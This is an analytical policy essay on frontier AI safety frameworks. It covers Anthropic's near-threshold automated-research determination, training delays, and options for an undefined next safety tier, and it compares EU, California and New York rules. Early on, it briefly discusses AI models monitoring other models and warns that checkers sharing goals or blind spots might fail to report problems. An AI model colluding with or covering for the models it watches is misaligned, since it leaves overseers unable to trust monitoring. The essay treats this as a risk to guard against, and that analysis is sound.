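The most distinctive plan is for what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or models. The plan addresses a danger Anthropic's filing describes, that research by AI could become too complex for any group of people to understand and control. It also fits the threshold better than protecting the weights does, because if AI systems do much of the research, harm can begin inside the company without anyone stealing anything.

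Such monitoring has to keep up with the work it covers. If the amount of work AI agents do doubles each quarter while human reviewers can examine only a fixed amount, a team that reviews 8 percent of the work today will review 1 percent after nine months. Anthropic therefore has to let AI do most of the checking, which makes the monitoring only as reliable as the checking models. If those models share the goals or blind spots of the models they watch, they may fail to report problems even when the records are complete.

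Anthropic has lowered its security requirements more than any others. The need for security has grown, though Karnofsky may be right that the earlier target was out of reach. A thief who stole a model that doubles the pace of research would gain an advantage in building every later model, including ones without safeguards.

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A policy that sets out in advance what happens when a threshold is crossed should leave little to evaluate. The goals already existed, and Anthropic had been working on some of them before the determination. The open questions were how quickly it had to achieve them and what it would do if it fell short.

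### The delay before the next training run

Anthropic did more than these plans require. The delay that Mathur reported, from November to January, applies to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Zinner's list of plans for the threshold includes neither this delay nor the higher standards for starting the run.

The sequence improves on OpenAI's experience with Astra, which trained for some time before the company had its strongest protections in place. Standards that apply before training also suit this threshold because a new model can speed up research as soon as staff start to use it, even if the company never releases it.

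At 1.9 times the old pace, a two-month delay covers as much progress as almost four months did before. But postponing a training run does not stop research. Anthropic's staff can keep using Model 4 to improve their algorithms, and the model they start training in January may be better as a result. If all progress had stopped for those two months, the average pace over a year would have fallen from 1.9x to about 1.6x, below the threshold. The delay gives the safety and security teams more time before a stronger model exists, but unless Anthropic also slows its research, it does little to lower the pace that the threshold measures.

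In two months, staff could extend monitoring to more of the development work or tighten access to the weights, but they could not build defences against a determined state, which Anthropic had expected in 2025 to need at this level.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards the laws he was proposing, which would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers had to slow down enough to get through this stage safely. Anthropic had also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access similar to an employee's. They could shorten the months-long delay before reviewers learn what the company knows, if they can report a threshold crossing while it is happening.

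Anthropic may also change the rule again. UA.News reports that the company was considering a policy update to keep humans in control of how it develops its most capable models. The company did not expect that it could safely use Claude to design and build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight. A ban on developing models without that oversight would give outsiders something more definite to check than a rate of progress, because a developer can show who approved each step of a training run. But the ban would not cover most of the acceleration that METR found, which came from people who were still in charge of the work.

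McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what further steps it was taking on safety and security. The filing five days later covered part of this. To judge the determination, readers most need the forecast behind it, including the models it covers and the dates by which Anthropic expects the doubling.

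## What a framework should require when the next level is undefined

A developer whose model is close to a threshold may not have defined safeguards for the next tier. It could stop until it has defined them, apply the strictest existing standard, or add interim safeguards. It could also write an affirmative case for the particular model, publish a risk assessment and go ahead, or leave the decision to an outside body. Most real policies combine two or three of these options.

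### Stopping until the next tier is defined

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a rule of this kind for Critical models, and Anthropic's first policy had a version of it. Applying the rule requires no knowledge of the next tier. It also makes developers bear the consequences of being unprepared, since a company that expects to reach the threshold in a year can avoid having to stop by designing the safeguards now.

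The main objection is that the developer writes the standard that ends the stop, and the risk of falling behind competitors makes an easy standard tempting. Anthropic took 20 months to go from describing ASL-3 to activating it. Yet *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company facing a six-month stop would have good reason to decide that a weak standard is enough, or that its model is still just below the threshold.

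The rule would be harder to evade if the developer had to stop as soon as it could not rule out a crossing, and if someone else judged the new standard. But stopping earlier means more false alarms. Suppose the chance of a crossing averages 30 percent when a developer stops. At the earlier ratio, where missing safeguards are 20 times as harmful as unneeded ones, going ahead has an expected loss of 0.3 × 20, or 6 units a month. The expected loss from unneeded safeguards would be only 0.7 units, but an unneeded standstill is more harmful. If it is ten times as harmful, stopping has an expected loss of 7 units, which makes it slightly worse than going ahead.

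Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Companies could not end the pause by writing their own standard, and no American competitor could use the pause to get ahead.

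Amodei rejects a pause partly because it would not bind developers abroad, and he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. He also points to AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. The answer would matter because better verification and diplomacy could meet an objection about China but not an objection to pausing itself.

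### Applying the strictest existing standard

Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for work with microbes. The standard guidance is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2020), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. Level 4 is for agents that often kill, can infect laboratory workers through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. Staff work in sealed laboratories, wearing suits with their own air supply or using closed cabinets.

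The guidance also covers poorly studied agents. If an agent has a close or identical antigenic relationship to a level 4 agent, meaning that the immune system recognises the two as alike, the laboratory should handle it at level 4 until there is enough data to move it to another level. The strictest conditions therefore apply by default, and anyone who wants lighter ones has to produce the evidence.

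Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 when it applied ASL-3 without having found that the model needed it. The great advantage of such a default is speed. The standard already exists and staff know how to meet it, so the developer can apply it on the day the doubt arises.

The comparison fails when a model is already under the strictest existing standard. A virologist with an unknown relative of Ebola can handle it in a level 4 laboratory. When Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be near the higher weapons threshold, the company's strictest standard, ASL-3, already applied to the model, so the default would have changed nothing.

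Virologists also have time to study a sample, because it stays the same while they work. Anthropic, by contrast, found that laboratory trials of its models' biological abilities take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end. The biosafety default also covers few agents, whereas nearly every new frontier model is closely related to one that already worried its developer. Few people need access to a deadly virus, but a developer that kept every doubtful model under equivalent containment would have little left to sell.

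A better version of the default would count any published standard as existing, whoever wrote it. For security, this would have meant holding Mythos 5 to RAND's SL4, which Anthropic recommends to the industry but has not itself promised to meet. Karnofsky's objection is that reaching such a level could take years, so a strict default can turn into a stop. Deployment safeguards have no comparable outside standard, but a developer could borrow from another risk area. OpenAI, for instance, could apply the isolation and monitoring it built for Critical cyber models to a model that might be Critical in biology. This would help against theft and misbehaviour inside the company, but much less against a customer asking about viruses.

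### Adding interim safeguards

A developer can also give a near-threshold model protections that its tier does not require. The developer only needs to know what might plausibly go wrong first, not what the next tier involves. Anthropic's extra biology filters on Fable 5 were one such measure.

On November 30, Amodei announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), staff can still use the model for safety and security research during the wait if Anthropic has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successors.

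Such measures are quick and fairly cheap, so a developer can justify them at low probabilities. A 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold is a good reason to filter one subject but not to close down a research programme.

The drawback of these measures is that nobody can show they are enough. The developer chooses them without a standard to measure them against, and may simply choose what its budget and schedule allow. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, still called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and thought that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

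The length of the wait matters a lot if models arrive quickly. Suppose a developer finishes a significantly better model every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its capability researchers use the previous model for a third of the time and the newest for the rest. With a 60-day wait, they are always one or two models behind, and with a 90-day wait, two or three. But the researchers can keep improving algorithms with the older models, so even the 90-day wait would slow research by much less than its length suggests.

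Interim safeguards also tend to have no end date. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company could drop them as easily as it adopted them, or keep them for years in place of a real standard. A framework could prevent this by giving interim safeguards a deadline, say 90 days, by which the developer must either define the next tier or write an affirmative case.

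### Writing an affirmative case for the model

An affirmative case, which safety engineers call a safety case, concerns one model and does not depend on tiers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish three arguments: that the model lacks the dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

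Tests no longer support the argument that a near-threshold model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The safety case then has to rest on the safeguards and, where the danger is a model acting on its own, on the model's behaviour. This is an advantage, because it directs attention to the share of attacks that would get through rather than to a dispute over which side of the threshold the model is on.

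In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Their main advantage is timing, since a case written at release comes too late to prevent theft or harm during development. Writing one before Astra's training would have meant explaining why the existing containment was good enough for whatever the run might produce.

It is also harder to write, because testers cannot examine a model that does not exist yet. The developer has to forecast what the training run could produce, show that its containment would hold for the most capable plausible result, and plan tests along the way. Suppose the containment is adequate up to a certain level of ability, and the developer sees a 10 percent chance that the model will exceed that level. If tests during training would catch nine out of ten such cases in time, the chance of an uncontained model falls to 1 percent. Readers can dispute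 either figure more easily than a general assurance that the run is safe.

The strongest objection is that the developer both writes the case and decides whether it is convincing. A skilled team can write a plausible argument for almost any model it wants to train. METR's call for falsifiable predictions in the Opus 4.6 report suggests a partial remedy. If the developer names in advance the observations that would defeat its argument, it cannot quietly reinterpret them later.

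Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early, imperfect work of this kind. He compares company commitments to the first version of a product, released to find its faults and improve it. He suggests that critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions. An affirmative case suits this test well, because in each new case the developer can list the gaps in the last one and say which it has closed. The approach works less well if a single early mistake could be catastrophic, since the developer would have no chance to revise its case.

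### Publishing a risk assessment and proceeding

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment with Risk Reports and narrower promises about delay. It must explain in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but no rating automatically stops training or deployment.

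Anthropic's reason is competition. The total risk from AI depends on all developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause by one company raises or lowers total risk depends on how much of its model's use moves to riskier rivals. Suppose a careful developer's model causes 1 unit of expected harm a year, and the same use of a rival's model would cause 3. If the careful developer withdraws its model and a third of the use moves to the rival, the total stays the same. If half moves, the total rises by 0.5 units. If a tenth moves, it falls by 0.7 units.

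The argument is therefore weakest for the first model with a new dangerous ability, because misusers cannot get that ability from a rival. Near-threshold models are often the first to have such an ability. The concern about losing influence and research access is harder to quantify, but it depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed competitive after pausing, OpenAI for 11 days and Anthropic for at least six weeks, but these cases are weak evidence about a pause lasting years.

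Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its automated research threshold. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. If a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

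Neither promise to delay covers the most likely case, in which at least one rival is close behind and at least one has unconvincing safeguards. Amodei has said that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that this case is normal in the industry. So when Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, it probably had no duty to delay. The policy still left the company free to delay, and it did.

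The remaining checks are procedural. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on the argument that its own share is small, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to get governments to act. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and redactions prevent the public from judging the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their findings, including whether the redactions were reasonable, but cannot block a model.

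The argument for publishing and proceeding is that it is honest about what a company will do. If everyone expects a company to rewrite its promise to stop, the promise protects nobody, but the public at least gets a warning from a candid report. A false alarm also causes almost no disruption. The objection is that the rule permits any level of risk as long as the company describes it. Mowshowitz values the reports but does not see how a law could specify one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one document for California's law and another, the RSP, that it treats as its real policy.

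A company could partly answer this objection by stating in advance which rating would make it stop. The report would then have consequences, and outsiders would notice if the company moved the limit. Anthropic's current policy does not set such a limit.

### Giving the decision to an outside body

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework of legal duties for developers of the most capable models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises it. Outside experts would test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed these up. A government agency could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than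 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

This rule answers the competition argument because the agency's decision binds careful and careless developers alike. It also reduces the incentive to find that a model has "not yet" crossed the threshold, because an agency with the same evidence and no share in the profits has less reason to wait.

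Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that approving individual models is bound to fail because, they argue, neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may turn out to be. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a good objection to an agency that approves every model it cannot prove dangerous. It is weaker if the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, though with today's poor tests, such an agency might approve so few models that the rule would in effect halt new ones.

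The agency's powers therefore have to cover doubtful cases. Anthropic once hoped that governments and other companies would act when a model reached a threshold, but found that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed one weakened the case for action. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October 2026 would have let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. A model near a threshold would rarely meet that condition, because it is unclear whether it can do such harm at all.

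### What the law requires now

European rules come closest to addressing an undefined tier. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and providers can show that they comply by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each major risk, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached.

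Signatories also describe, at a high level, the safeguards they would need once a model reached each tier. They estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached, and they explain their assumptions. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for gains in ability after the assessment, poor elicitation, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

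Complying with the Code now requires much of what Anthropic promised in 2023 and withdrew in 2025. Astra has reached Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber tier, so the Code's wording also appears to require OpenAI to define a higher one.

The Code is weaker on detail. A high-level description of safeguards could be as general as "stronger than the present ones", and the Code sets no minimum size for the safety margin. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the office can check them more closely than the public can.

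California's SB 53 does not require developers to define a tier they have not reached, keep a safety margin or forecast when they will reach the tier. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they choose safeguards in response. The law allows several tiers but does not require them. A company can rewrite a rule under pressure, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, so a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

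New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not the model's tier had been defined. The amended act dropped this ban and mostly follows California's approach of publication and incident reports. The Decoder groups Illinois' SB 315 with these two laws as a transparency measure that Anthropic supported. Disclosure rules will reveal when a company has not defined its next tier, but they will not require it to do so.

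Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the announcement of its June framework, concedes that transparency alone is no longer sufficient. In November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
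- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block both releases and internal training, through a defined administrative process.
- Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee.
- After training a model with significantly greater abilities, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
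- Authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The last principle is an if-then rule like those in the companies' own frameworks, but with the government in charge of it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its purpose as moderating how fast abilities advance across the industry. Someone still has to write the standard for each level, and the law has to specify whether a model that is ready before its standard must wait. The published accounts of the proposal do not settle this.

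Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they followed the regulations. This would help when the next tier is undefined, because a court can judge whether a company was careful without knowing its model's tier. But liability comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that tests and audits would have real consequences. He also thinks the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. Bullock agrees with much of the essay but expects Anthropic to oppose strong bills in practice. The prospects in Congress are uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they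 passed.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement. Their model framework includes thresholds with safety margins, safeguards specified in advance, and a commitment to pause if the developer cannot achieve those safeguards.

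Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
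| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies' best practices score lowest in analysis and evaluation, which includes risk limits and thresholds. A company could more than double its score there by copying its peers and still get less than half the marks. In governance, by contrast, good examples exist, but most companies have not followed them.

Companies scored poorly on the points that matter most for an undefined tier. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could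 let the whole industry lower its standards together.

The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they measure whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Graders also had to use their judgment. The assessment predates the changes of 2026, so Anthropic earned its 34 percent under the policy that still contained the commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

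### Combining the rules

The easier rules offer little assurance and the strict ones are burdensome when the alarm is false, so a framework should apply them in sequence. As soon as the developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed into the next tier, it should apply interim safeguards and the strictest outside security standard it can meet. By a fixed deadline, it should present an affirmative case to someone with the power to reject it. If the case fails or the developer has none, it should stop developing more capable models until the next tier has a standard. Most false alarms would be resolved before development had to stop, and the developer would know the deadline from the first day.

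The weak point of this sequence is its reliance on an outside judge, which no American law yet provides. Without one, the developer decides whether its own case is good enough and can simply publish it and proceed.

| Rule | Works without knowing the next tier? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it resist rewriting under pressure? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until the tier is defined | Yes | Partly; a published standard is visible, a halt in training much less so | Poorly if the developer writes the standard, better if others do | Very high |
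| Apply the strictest existing standard | Only if a stricter standard exists somewhere | Yes, with audits against a published standard | Fairly well if the standard comes from outside the company | Moderate for safeguards already in use; high for SL4 |
| Add interim safeguards | Yes | Partly; filters are easier to test than internal limits | Poorly without a deadline | Low |
| Write an affirmative case | Yes | Partly; reviewers need private evidence | Moderately if the developer states in advance what would defeat the case | Moderate, mostly staff time and some delay |
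| Publish a risk assessment and proceed | Yes | Partly; the report is public but key evidence may not be | Poorly, since no rating forces a stop | Very low |
| Let an outside body decide | Only if the law specifies what happens in doubtful cases | Yes, if the body publishes its reasons | Best against company pressure, less so against political pressure | Moderate to high, depending on how long a decision takes |
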